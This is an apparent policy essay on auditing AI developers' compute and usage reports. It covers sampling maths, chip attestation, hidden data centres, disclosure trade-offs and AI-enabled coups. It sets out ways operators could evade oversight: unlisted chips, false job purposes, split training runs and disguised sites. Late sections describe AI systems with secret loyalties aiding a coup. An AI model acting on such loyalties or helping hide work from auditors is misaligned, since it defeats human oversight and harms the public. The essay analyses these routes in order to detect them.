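An auditor who doubts a log can repeat some of the work it records. For inference, the log would have to contain the request, the exact model version and the random numbers used to choose each token. The auditor runs the request again and compares the output, allowing for small rounding differences between chips. For training, developers save copies of the weights at intervals. The auditor starts from one copy, trains it on the recorded data and checks that the result is close to the next copy.

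If a fraction *f* of the recorded jobs is false and the auditor re-runs *n* jobs chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false job is:

*1 − (1 − f)^n*

If 1 per cent of reported jobs are false, an auditor who checks 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false job. If only one in 10,000 is false, the chance falls to 3 per cent, so the auditor should sample more heavily from sensitive users and models.

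Re-running a thousandth of Larkfield's internal inference would occupy about 100 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $1.8 million a year at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour each. Larkfield would also have to keep old versions of its software and let the auditor run unreleased models in a secure place. Re-running can test only the jobs in the log. To find work that Larkfield never logged, the auditor would have to add up all the recorded jobs and idle time and compare the sum with the provider's total.

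### Inspections and chips that report on themselves

On-site inspection needs no new technology, and the main obstacle is that inspectors lack the legal right to enter. An inspector could choose serial numbers from the company's inventory and look for those chips in the racks, which would expose chips that had moved elsewhere. The inspector could then choose chips from the racks and look for them in the inventory, which would expose chips the company had not declared.

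A server could check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. The server, at a known place, sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. An operator can make the chip appear further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it appear closer, because the signal can't travel faster. The test fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device. The test could confirm an inventory of chips without an inspector's visit, but it wouldn't show how anyone used them.

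That would require the chip to attest to its workload. Nvidia's H100 and some processors from AMD and Intel have a "trusted execution environment", a protected area whose contents the data-centre operator can't read or change. The chip can sign a statement about the code running there, and an outsider can check the signature. Larkfield might use this to prove how many hours a particular model version ran, without revealing the weights or the requests.

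In 2024, Heim and colleagues found that developers had not yet fully tested these techniques in commercial use, and that methods for proving facts about training had been explored less than methods for auditing finished models. Better chips would also not be enough by themselves. Chips outside the scheme produce no statements, so a regulator would still need an independent count of all the chips.

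### Catching a false report

Suppose Larkfield has another 40,000 H100-equivalents that work only for its chief executive, who wants to hide them. How many people he would need to involve depends on the lie:

| False entry | Evidence against it | Who would have to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the chips out of the report | Provider's bills, chip sales, electricity use | The cloud company, and staff who prepare the total |
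| Count them as inference for customers | Customer invoices, token logs, outside network traffic | Finance staff and log administrators |
| Count them as product engineering | Job and account logs, what the engineers know | Log administrators and the head of engineering |

Leaving the chips out of the report is risky because the cloud company's bills would show 440,000 H100-equivalents, not the reported 400,000. The electricity meter is weaker evidence. At 1,453 watts each, 40,000 H100s draw about 58 megawatts, but the declared 400,000 H100-equivalents could draw 581 megawatts if they were all H100s, or 330 if they were all the more efficient GB200s. An investigator would have to know which chips were in the building to notice the extra 58 megawatts.

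If Larkfield called the work customer inference, its total would match every outside record, so the auditor would have to compare tokens with income. The report would show 140,000 H100-equivalents serving customers, while the invoices accounted for only about 100,000. Free users could explain some of the gap, so the auditor would also need the logs for free accounts. The chief executive might invent a customer to cover the rest, but that customer would need a bank account and a source of money.

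The third lie involves the fewest people, and no company outside Larkfield holds a record that would contradict it. An embedded evaluator could ask the product engineers whether they had used 70,000 H100-equivalents or 30,000. An evaluator who saw only documents chosen by management would probably miss the lie, so private interviews matter. METR has proposed that developers allow them.

### An order of introduction

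Developers could start within months by producing usage reports from their existing job and model logs, sending daily fingerprints to an outside body, and having the evaluators they already host review the reports. Staff would be the main cost. METR's team at Anthropic has six people. METR raised about $71 million in commitments for all its projects in the six months to August 2026, so it may be able to afford more of this work without taking money from the companies it assesses.

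Compute providers should report quarterly totals next. They already have the billing data, so most of the work would be legal. Legislators would have to require reports on domestic customers and choose an agency to combine the figures. Workload classification could follow as a trial. Until its error rate in real data centres is known, its results would be used only to prompt questions.

Chip registers and inspections need new legal powers and trained staff. They should begin with companies that own their data centres, because provider reports are least independent there. Auditors could introduce re-running at the same time, starting with unreleased models and versions without safeguards.

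Hardware attestation should come last, since developers can take the earlier steps with the chips they already have. If regulators required it only in new chips, older chips would soon make up a small share of the total. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in gigawatts, roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, chips installed before the requirement would make up about a third of a developer's capacity after one year and a ninth after two.

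## What could still be hidden?

Most of these checks start from a list, such as a seller's invoices, a provider's bills or a developer's job log. A large activity is hard to hide if several companies record it independently, but easier if the chips are on no list, an entry gives a false purpose, the work is split across many small entries, or the law exempts it from reporting. Some uses are also too small for any practical reporting rule to cover. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check compliance and possible ways to evade each one, and recommends combining methods.

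### Chips that nobody can account for

Suppose that 10 million H100-equivalents exist and regulators can't account for 2 per cent of them. If one actor held all 200,000 and ran them at 35 per cent utilisation for 90 days (7.776 × 10^6 seconds), they would perform:

*200,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP*

That is more than five times the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws.

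Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two per cent of that stock is 400,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in that time would take only about 37,000, or 0.18 per cent of the stock. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows as fast, it will be about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and 0.07 per cent of it would be enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

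These figures assume that each chip performs 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI lists the H100's 8-bit speed as 1.979 × 10^15, so a developer that could train in 8-bit might get almost twice as much compute from the same hardware.

Two per cent may be too low. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from a count of 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to a named company. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million had gone to Chinese buyers and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that further research could trace many of these chips but would still leave around a million, or 5 per cent of the total, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Most of the untraced chips probably belong to ordinary buyers who had no reason to announce their purchases.

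The ownership figures also leave out chips smuggled into China, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Epoch AI assumes that chips take about three months to install after sale, so it estimates that only 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025. A buyer who had diverted 400,000 chips could claim that the building for them wasn't ready and that they were among the roughly 4 million not yet running.

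### Finding a secret data centre

Researchers know less about where chips are than about who bought them. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, across 86 sites, up from the 15 per cent that Koopmanschap and Barten cite from an earlier version. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many obscure sites under 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

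The best visible sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts but may need only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 would fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

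Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, based on a test in which software found every one above that size in a sample of satellite images and missed all four below it. This is a single analysis of sites that nobody had tried to disguise, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that an owner could actively hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

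Electricity use can also help reveal a hidden data center. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, enough to look for in grid records. But some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state might be able to generate that much in secret. A large, steady load could also come from cryptocurrency mining. US officials have identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. And because chips' performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year, a 10-megawatt site could hold about two and a half times as much compute after two years.

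*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a training cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could be hidden on the seabed. It finds that power and cooling would be manageable but maintenance would be a severe obstacle. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and many common faults need someone to clean or reconnect a part by hand. Satellites would probably not detect the heat from a working site at the depths used so far. They would have a better chance of detecting its construction, because only 20 to 30 ships in the world may be able to lay the power cable, and their movements can be tracked.

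Teague and colleagues think a government would more likely choose an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) also expects that a well-hidden site with strong security would be hard to detect through inspections and satellite images. Estimates of the overall chance of detection therefore rest largely on judgement. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI 2040 scenario team modelled covert projects, but many of its members had different intuitions and the team remains substantially uncertain.

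### False purposes and missing jobs

A developer that declares its hardware can still hide what it uses the hardware for. Some false explanations would attract attention. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. A claim to be generating training data would be more believable because every large developer generates it.

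Random checks are effective against false labels under the right conditions. If 2 per cent of jobs are misreported and an auditor checks 100 at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

*1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87 per cent*

The calculation holds only if the false jobs are in the log the auditor samples. If Larkfield leaves them all out, the chance of finding one is zero whether the auditor checks 100 jobs or 100,000. If Larkfield leaves out nine in ten, about 0.2 per cent of the remaining entries are false, and an auditor who checks 100 jobs will find a false one only 18 per cent of the time. The auditor therefore has to check the log against the provider's total before relying on a sample.

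The auditor also has to recognise when a job's stated purpose is false, and a test of political persuasion may look much like a real campaign. If auditors recognised only one false purpose in four, the 87 per cent would fall to about 39 per cent.

The chance of finding a false job also depends on how the auditor chooses the sample. Suppose Larkfield's log has 10,000 jobs, and the only false one uses a tenth of all the compute. A random sample of 100 jobs would include it 1 per cent of the time. If the auditor instead picked 100 chip-hours at random and examined the job each belonged to, the sample would almost certainly include it (1 − 0.9^100 is more than 99.99 per cent). This method makes large false jobs easy to find, but small ones become even less likely to appear in the sample.

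### Divided work and weaker thresholds

A company could also divide its work among subsidiaries, partners and cloud providers so that no single report looks unusual. An agency that added up all the reports could still detect the combined work, but it would have more trouble tracking work done in other countries. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction to get around checks that depend on the location or shipment of chips.

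Training is harder to split across sites than inference. Newer methods need less communication between sites, although it is unclear how quickly they are improving. If a developer could spread 37,000 H100-equivalents evenly over four sites without losing speed, each site would have about 9,250, just below the size that is reliably detectable by satellite. The four sites together could still complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days.

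Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which rose to prominence with less compute than its American rivals. If, for example, the required compute fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027, far below the legal threshold.

Legislators could lower the threshold to keep up, and one treaty proposal would already prohibit training above 10^24. But whenever they lowered it tenfold, inspectors would have to find sites a tenth of the size:

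| Training compute, FLOP | H100-equivalents needed for 90 days | Share of 20 million | Would satellites find an undisguised single site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 370,000 | 1.8% | Yes, reliably |
| 10^26 | 37,000 | 0.18% | Yes, reliably |
| 10^25 | 3,700 | 0.018% | Doubtful |
| 10^24 | 370 | 0.0018% | Very unlikely |

Ordinary commercial training is also moving above the existing threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A fixed threshold therefore covers more routine models each year while missing efficient ones that may be just as capable.

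Running models is getting cheaper too. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If the slowest decline came entirely from using less compute, a workload that needed 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 11,000 a year later. Cheaper chips and lower profit margins explain some of the decline, so the saving in compute is probably smaller. But training thresholds don't count inference at all, so a developer could stay below the threshold when training a model and then run millions of copies of it.

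A hidden cluster doesn't necessarily give its owner an advantage over everyone else. Rivals and governments can use more efficient models too, and 37,000 H100-equivalents would be a tiny share of the world's compute. A hidden cluster of that size matters most if its owner also has a better model or algorithm than anyone else, or needs only enough capability to overcome a particular weak institution.

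### Uses too small to notice

By the same arithmetic as for Larkfield, 100 H100-equivalents could run about 125 to 750 copies of a large model at once. That is enough for a sizeable lobbying or hacking operation, and the hardware would fit in the shipping container. If the operator used an open-weight model, no AI developer would have a log of the work, though the model would be somewhat less capable than the leading closed models.

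A regulator could require reports from every owner of at least 100 chips. That many chips need about 0.1 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that draw more than that. Checking them all would be expensive and would still miss people who rented a few chips for an afternoon. For uses this small, an investigator would do better to look for the effects, such as stolen data or a sudden flood of political messages, or to hear from someone who took part.

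### Secrecy allowed by law

Some military projects can stay hidden without anyone making a false statement, because exceptions in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act can cover them. According to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, Congress and the public often can't even find out which types of AI system the Pentagon is adopting or how well they work. Private companies own many of the systems, and the institute questions whether the Pentagon itself has the data it needs to monitor them.

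The amount of hidden compute can be large. *U.S. Spy Agencies Experience $9 Billion AI Chip Reality Check* describes a secret budget initiative, uncovered by the *New York Times*, to buy AI chips and supporting infrastructure for the intelligence agencies. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Amazon's Indiana campus at about $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 each. At that price, $9 billion would buy the equivalent of 180,000 H100s, nearly five times as many as a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP requires. The agencies want Nvidia hardware, which may cost more than Amazon's own chips, so the true number could be lower.

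### Factions, companies and governments

How much someone can hide depends on which records they control:

| | Faction inside a company | Whole company | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Its own accounts, perhaps some logs | All internal records | Classification, access to sites, some suppliers |
| Cannot easily control | Finance records, other teams' logs | Cloud bills, chip sales, electricity records | Foreign satellites and spies |
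| Can most easily hide | Small uses and false purposes | Unreleased capabilities, division of compute | Entire projects from its own public |
| People who might expose it | Colleagues outside the group | Employees and suppliers | Officials, contractors and foreign agents |

A faction controls the fewest records, but it may also need the least compute. If the chief executive leads it, it can start to resemble the case in the second column, because he can order staff to approve the project and limit who sees the logs.

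A company might not need to hide any chips to keep its AI progress secret. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that a developer could conceal an intelligence explosion without government help and with its data centres in plain view. In such an explosion, AI speeds up AI research so much that it soon surpasses people in every important field. The post considers several objections that make lasting secrecy doubtful: training powerful models might require interaction with many customers, foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. But a few months of secrecy might be enough if progress were that fast.

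Governments can hide physical projects as well. Chinese scientists built a prototype machine for making advanced chips in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, according to a Reuters investigation carried by OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor, yet Reuters revealed the project only after the team had finished the prototype. CSET likewise thinks the United States and its allies lack a reliable system for tracking China's progress in AI.

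A company and a government that cooperate are harder to expose than either alone. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that company leaders planning to take power would want the president on their side from the start. If they kept him uninformed and an employee spoke up, the White House might shut the project down. If they had already persuaded him that secrecy protected the country from China, he would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor. Classification would also help the company keep the project secret, and the government would no longer review the company's reports independently.

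### Would somebody speak?

Large secret projects need many people, though, and some of them may talk. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to verify what developers do. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources, including spies, leaks and interviews, as highly feasible within a year. People can also reveal intent, which satellite images and compute logs don't record.

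A secret is much harder to keep when more people know it. Suppose each person who understands a secret has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 such people, the secret would have a 13 per cent chance of lasting the year (0.99^200). If AI did the work of 180 of them, that chance would rise to 82 per cent (0.99^20). The 1 per cent is illustrative, and real people influence one another. An organiser would also choose loyal staff and tell most of them only part of the plan, which would make leaks less likely.

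In Forethought's coup scenario, AI could develop autonomous weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle. The people who remained might also know less. A technician who replaces faulty cables knows that a large cluster exists but may not know what it is doing. The researchers, analysts and log administrators who would know work mostly on computers, so AI may replace them before the technician. If that happens, the remaining employees will still be able to expose an undeclared site, but not a lie about what a declared site is for.

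That point had not arrived by late 2026, judging by Epoch AI's test of models on office work and Anthropic's figures for its own research. Leading companies therefore still had many employees who could notice a dangerous project. But an employee needs evidence and someone to take it to. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* advises potential whistleblowers to decide in advance what they would need to see, whom they would contact and what proof might persuade that person.

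*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, argues that AI will make human intelligence sources more important, because it will fill other channels with disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure. If AI also replaces the people who could become sources, investigators will depend more on fewer people. A usage report's human-review field would give some warning of this. If Larkfield reported that people had checked 60 per cent of its internal AI work one year and 5 per cent the next, readers would have much less reason to expect an employee to notice a false entry.

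## Who should see the information, and what would disclosure cost?

An accurate usage report does little good if it goes only to people with a reason to keep quiet about it, and may do harm if someone can use it against rivals or critics. Under Forethought's plan, several independent recipients would see whatever a developer can't publish, and auditors would check the redactions. Officials and legislators without technical training would depend on those auditors to hold a developer to account. The confidential version would also go to academics, allied countries, civil society groups and journalists where that is safe.

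### What each recipient could do

| Recipient | Possible use of a report | Possible abuse or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Compare it with what they have seen; refuse work, resign or alert others | Sell it to a rival or foreign state; keep quiet to protect their shares |
| Company board | Question or dismiss the chief executive | Hide bad news from investors and regulators |
| Auditors | Check figures against logs; challenge redactions | Soften findings to keep a client |
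| Executive branch | Investigate, cancel contracts, prosecute | Demand the strongest models for itself; put pressure on critics |
| Legislators of all major parties | Hold hearings, summon witnesses, change the law | Leak selected figures for party advantage |
| Courts | Order disclosure, stop unlawful use, protect whistleblowers | Act too late; seal evidence the public needs |
| Allied governments | Warn others; set conditions on trade or cooperation | Pass commercial secrets to their own companies |
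| Rival companies | Spot implausible technical claims | Copy a strategy, speed up or collude |
| Journalists and the public | Investigate, protest, vote, take their business elsewhere | Misread figures; expose sensitive details |

The people who understand the figures best often have the least power to act on them. An engineer at Larkfield may know that the product team never used 70,000 H100-equivalents, but she can't summon the chief executive to a hearing. A legislator with that power may not know which entry to ask about.

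*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, proposes a shorter list of recipients. A board that oversees internal deployment would inform employees with access to internal models, because they may not know everything a model can do or how the company plans to use it. If internal use became a matter of national security, the board would also inform a government agency, which could veto some high-stakes decisions.

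The same report recommends giving fewer people access to internal models as those models become more capable. That would make theft and misuse harder. But if only people with access received the information, fewer employees would know what was happening as the danger grew. A company could avoid this by, for example, letting 12 people run a model while telling 1,200 that the model exists, which office uses it and how much compute it takes.

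Allied governments could be useful recipients because a president can't dismiss them, but many would have little say over what they received. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites concerns that countries without much compute have little chance of influencing AI by governing chips. Unless a treaty gave these countries a right to reports, they would depend on the goodwill of the countries with the data centres.

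### The AI Futures Project's four options

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a paper on transparency to accompany AI 2040, its scenario for managing advanced AI. The paper is part of the scenario's "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and verify each other's compliance. Any transparency scheme would have to let the two governments do that without trusting each other, protect model weights from state hackers, and preserve consumers' access to the strongest AI. The paper finds four options that could meet these conditions:

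| Option | How it works | Share of algorithmic advances that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | The public can see nearly all algorithms, code and documentation, but not the weights or much of the training data | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Research takes place inside a guarded site with US and Chinese auditors; reports that both sides approve can leave, and so can the researchers | About 47% |
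| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors stay on site and can't send information out; only model weights leave | About 14% |
| Shutdown | Governments ban AI research that needs a lot of compute | No new advances to leak |

The percentages are very rough guesses, and the team says its members are not security experts. The guesses also don't show how fast the advances would leak, which could matter as much as the total. Even so, they help explain why the team prefers the first option. Almost half of the advances would leak even under filtered transparency, because researchers would carry ideas out in their heads, and publishing nearly everything would add only 20 percentage points. To bring the leaked share down to 14 per cent, governments would have to confine the researchers.

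Under total research transparency, companies would train and test models in research data centres, separate from those that run finished models for customers. An internal database would hold the code, prompts and written reasoning of AI systems, and anyone could request material from it. Anything that left the site would also go into a public database. A second internal database, which no person could read directly, would hold the weights and other sensitive data. Members of the public could buy compute at the site and run experiments on unfinished models, with the same access as the company's researchers.

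Limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte a second would make a model's weights harder to steal. A thief using the whole connection would need about 12 days to copy a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each. The limit would give defenders time to notice a theft but could not prevent one by itself.

The team prefers this option mainly because it would improve decisions by governments and companies. Officials now have to rely on AI companies' employees for up-to-date technical advice, although those employees have a stake in how the government regulates their employer. Rival companies could check one another's claims, since each would gain from exposing a competitor's reckless conduct. But they would share a bias against rules that restrict the whole industry, so the team wants independent experts to see the evidence too.

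Second, power would become harder to abuse. Published algorithms would help other companies and countries catch up, so no developer could easily keep a long lead. Anyone who trained a secret loyalty into a model would leave a public trail. Under filtered transparency, government auditors might be too busy to notice the loyalty, or might ignore it because they shared the company's politics. Someone planning to cheat also could not predict every analysis that outsiders might run on the logs. Public records would help courts, legislators and voters judge whether a regulator was protecting people or punishing a company it disliked.

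The paper lists further benefits for safety research and for handling unforeseen problems. The team accepts that covert projects would gain from published algorithms, and that leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the plan. They recommend it because they fear bad regulation more than covert projects. Someone who took the hidden clusters described in the previous section more seriously could reasonably choose differently, because better algorithms would let a small cluster do more.

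Only two parts of the plan concern who uses AI and with how much compute: the activity logs and the two governments' view of each other's data centres. Helping rivals catch up depends instead on publishing algorithms, and exposing a secret loyalty depends largely on publishing the training process. Governments can separate these kinds of information, since the shutdown option could rely on compute declarations and inspections without revealing any algorithms. The 67 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of what a usage report would give away.

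The plan offers less visibility into everyday use than a usage report would. It would require full logs when AI does research or construction in dangerous fields, such as work relevant to engineered pandemics. Most corporate work would count as lower risk, and companies could use models behind the frontier for it without any data being kept. If Larkfield's chief executive used an older model to plan a lobbying campaign, there might be no lasting record of his requests. A usage report could still show how much compute his office used, without anyone keeping what he wrote.

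### Costs to companies and users

A usage report reveals less than a published algorithm but can still expose a company's strategy. Charnock and colleagues warn that competitors could learn of a new training run from compute figures well before the model's release. They suggest that developers inform auditors and regulators first and publish some details after a short delay. Developers could also publish normalised figures, such as each activity's share of the total.

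Publishing shares of compute instead of absolute amounts hides less than it appears to, because outsiders can already estimate a large developer's total compute to within a factor of about two. Suppose rivals believed that Larkfield had between 280,000 and 560,000 H100-equivalents, and Larkfield published that training took 30 per cent. They could then estimate that training used between 84,000 and 168,000 of them. That range is probably too wide to reveal a launch date, but if the share doubled in the next quarter, rivals would know that Larkfield's plans had changed.

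Hostile states would be more interested in finding targets. Satellite images and building permits already reveal many large data centres, so confirming that one exists adds little risk. But publishing which building runs an unreleased cyber model would help attackers choose where to strike, and a list of the people who can copy its weights would help spies choose whom to approach. Charnock and colleagues think developers can generally describe how they train models to behave well, but that details of particular monitoring tools could help attackers evade those tools.

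Disclosure puts users' privacy at risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that monitoring compute means collecting information about what customers do with it. A customer's name and total compute use can be sensitive even if nobody reads their requests. A sudden rise in use might reveal that a law firm is preparing a large case or that an opposition party is preparing a new campaign. High thresholds would keep most people out of the records. In early 2024, renting enough compute for a 10^26 FLOP training run would have cost at least about $100 million, far beyond the budget of an individual or a university laboratory. But a threshold low enough to catch a small lobbying or hacking operation would also cover many ordinary businesses.

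Reports could also speed up the race between developers. Charnock and colleagues think the overall risk is small, but they fear that if a report showed one company moving compute from customers to AI research, others might feel forced to follow. The AI Futures Project expects total research transparency to slow the race, because a company gains little from an advance that its competitors can copy immediately. These views are compatible, because a usage report could show rivals that they were behind without giving them the means to catch up. Publishing the algorithms would reduce that risk. Secrecy can also cause racing if companies overestimate one another's progress.

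Both groups worry that developers who must publish embarrassing findings will stop looking for them. This is mostly a problem for capability reports, because a company can choose not to test whether its model manipulates voters. It would find it much harder to run a large data centre without recording which jobs used the chips. A law could require capability tests and let auditors see the results in confidence. Charnock and colleagues note that confidential reviews can make developers more open. They also warn that a developer may use a competitor's weak practices to excuse its own. If a rival reported that people checked 3 per cent of its AI's work, Larkfield might present its own 5 per cent as responsible.

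The work of reporting is a smaller drawback. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to do most of it at the start, when they list their internal models and set up a procedure, and much less for each later report.

### Strengthening the state

The most serious objection is that reports meant to prevent a seizure of power could help a government carry one out. Forethought considers heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Yet under existing laws, most confidential reports go to executive bodies, such as California's Office of Emergency Services.

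A president with Larkfield's full report could learn that an unreleased model was unusually good at cyber operations and demand exclusive use of it. He could find out which employees controlled the weights and have officials pressure them. If the report named customers, he could see which newspapers and opposition campaigns relied on Larkfield, and threaten its government contracts unless it dropped those customers.

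80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight could make it harder for AI companies to seize power but easier for officials. Longview Philanthropy's 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* lists "compute use transparency" and the logging of AI use among possible defences against secret loyalties, but warns that states could misuse such mechanisms to control the training of models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that oppressive governments could abuse chip registers, and that established AI companies could capture the regulator and use it to hold back academic and open-source research.

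A company and an agency may also both gain from keeping everyone else uninformed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests that developers who cooperate with the government might get protection for their data centres, secure energy supplies and faster permits. Those benefits would encourage reporting, but a company that depended on them would have a strong reason not to expose misconduct by the officials providing them.

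In reply, 80,000 Hours argues that power-seekers would find transparency measures harder to misuse than detailed research on how a takeover might happen. That comparison is fair, but such research is unusually easy to misuse, so this doesn't show that a report sent only to the president would be safe. It would be safer to send the same report to several recipients at once. The president would then know that his opponents had also seen the entry for the cyber model and could ask why Larkfield had stopped everyone else from using it.

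More recipients also mean more leaks. Suppose each one has a 30 per cent chance of raising the alarm about a suspicious report and a 2 per cent chance of leaking it to a hostile state. If they act independently, the chances are:

| Recipients | At least one raises the alarm | At least one leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% |
| 5 | 83% | 10% |
| 20 | More than 99.9% | 33% |

The percentages are illustrative, but they show why adding more recipients eventually creates more risk than protection. The recipients' independence also matters more than their number. A president's appointees and his party's legislators may all stay silent for the same reason, so five people with different loyalties could be a better check than 20 who owe their jobs to him.

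Legislators can further limit what any one recipient learns. An executive agency could receive totals for each company while auditors held the names of users and customers. Purpose limits would forbid officials from using the reports for purposes such as tax investigations or political research. An access log would record who opened each report, and an inspector general or court could review it for suspicious searches. For records of the government's own AI use, Longview Philanthropy suggests purpose limits and judicial control over access. It also wants auditing systems that protect privacy. Such a system might, for example, tell an official only whether any customer had exceeded a threshold.

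A government that ignores its courts could ignore these rules too. Legislators should therefore require only the information that recipients need, since officials can't abuse records that nobody has collected. They should also require the government to report on its own models and compute. If companies reported to the executive but the executive disclosed nothing about itself, reporting would widen the gap between the state and everyone else. Longview Philanthropy wants stronger tools for legislatures and courts to oversee government AI, especially in defence and intelligence.

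### What to publish, delay or keep confidential

Disclosure doesn't have to be all or nothing, because most of the danger comes from a few details. A division like this one would keep those details from the public:

| Field | Public each quarter | Public a quarter later | Trusted recipients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Share of the largest internal user, unnamed | Share of each department | Names of individuals and customers |
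| Model version | Number of unreleased models in use | Date each one's internal use began; general capabilities | Test results that could help someone misuse it |
| Safeguards | Whether any versions without safeguards are in use | Compute used by those versions | Who used them; how monitoring works |
| Access | Rough number of people | Number in each department | Who can retrain the model or copy its weights |
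| Purpose | List of broad classes | Compute for each class | Details of military and cyber work |
| Compute | Rounded total | Division between training, experiments and inference | Busiest weeks; location of sensitive work |
| Tokens | None | Internal total | Total for each user |
| Human review | Share of AI work that people check | Changes in the review process | Known weaknesses in the process |

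With a delay of one quarter, the public would learn of an event on the first day of the reporting period about six months after it happened. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about that long before releasing it, so competitors would often learn little that they wouldn't soon learn from a product launch. But six months could be far too long if someone were preparing a coup. Trusted recipients would therefore need the full report as soon as the developer filed it, and prompt notice of any sudden change during the quarter.

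The public would see immediately that Larkfield had about 400,000 H100-equivalents and that one internal user accounted for 40 per cent of its internal inference. Three months later, the public would learn that the largest user was the AI research department and that the chief executive's office had used 10 per cent. By then, the board, auditors and legislators would already know which twelve people in that office had used the model, and could have questioned them.

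Developers would still try to label ordinary embarrassments as security risks. A rule could make them justify redactions by having each one expire after two years unless an auditor agreed to extend it. If the developer and the auditor disagreed, the published version would include the auditor's objection, much as METR can already object in public to Anthropic's redactions.

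## Would it help prevent a coup?

Reports on AI use and compute would help most against plotters who relied on exclusive access to a strong model, because running a model at scale leaves records. The reports would help less against AI systems that openly obey a leader, and least against systems with a secret loyalty.

A plotter may need to control only a small share of the armed forces or of AI systems. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers don't want to fight each other and want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that the army already supports them, and if nobody contradicts them, the army soon falls in line. Davidson thinks a tenth of the armed forces could be enough. By the same reasoning, a secret loyalty in 10 per cent of AI systems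 might be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing during the crisis. He puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, but calls the number "very made up".

### Warning signs

Forethought's three risk factors would show up in different parts of the reports:

| Risk factor | Most useful information | Who could best use it | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to a leader | Model specification; share of the AI's work that people check | Employees, legislators, courts | Before deployment, if they can see the specification |
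| Secret loyalty | Training records; who can retrain the model | Auditors | Between training and deployment, or never |
| Exclusive access | Users, compute, date internal use began | Board, auditors, legislators | At the next report, or within days if unusual use triggers an alert |

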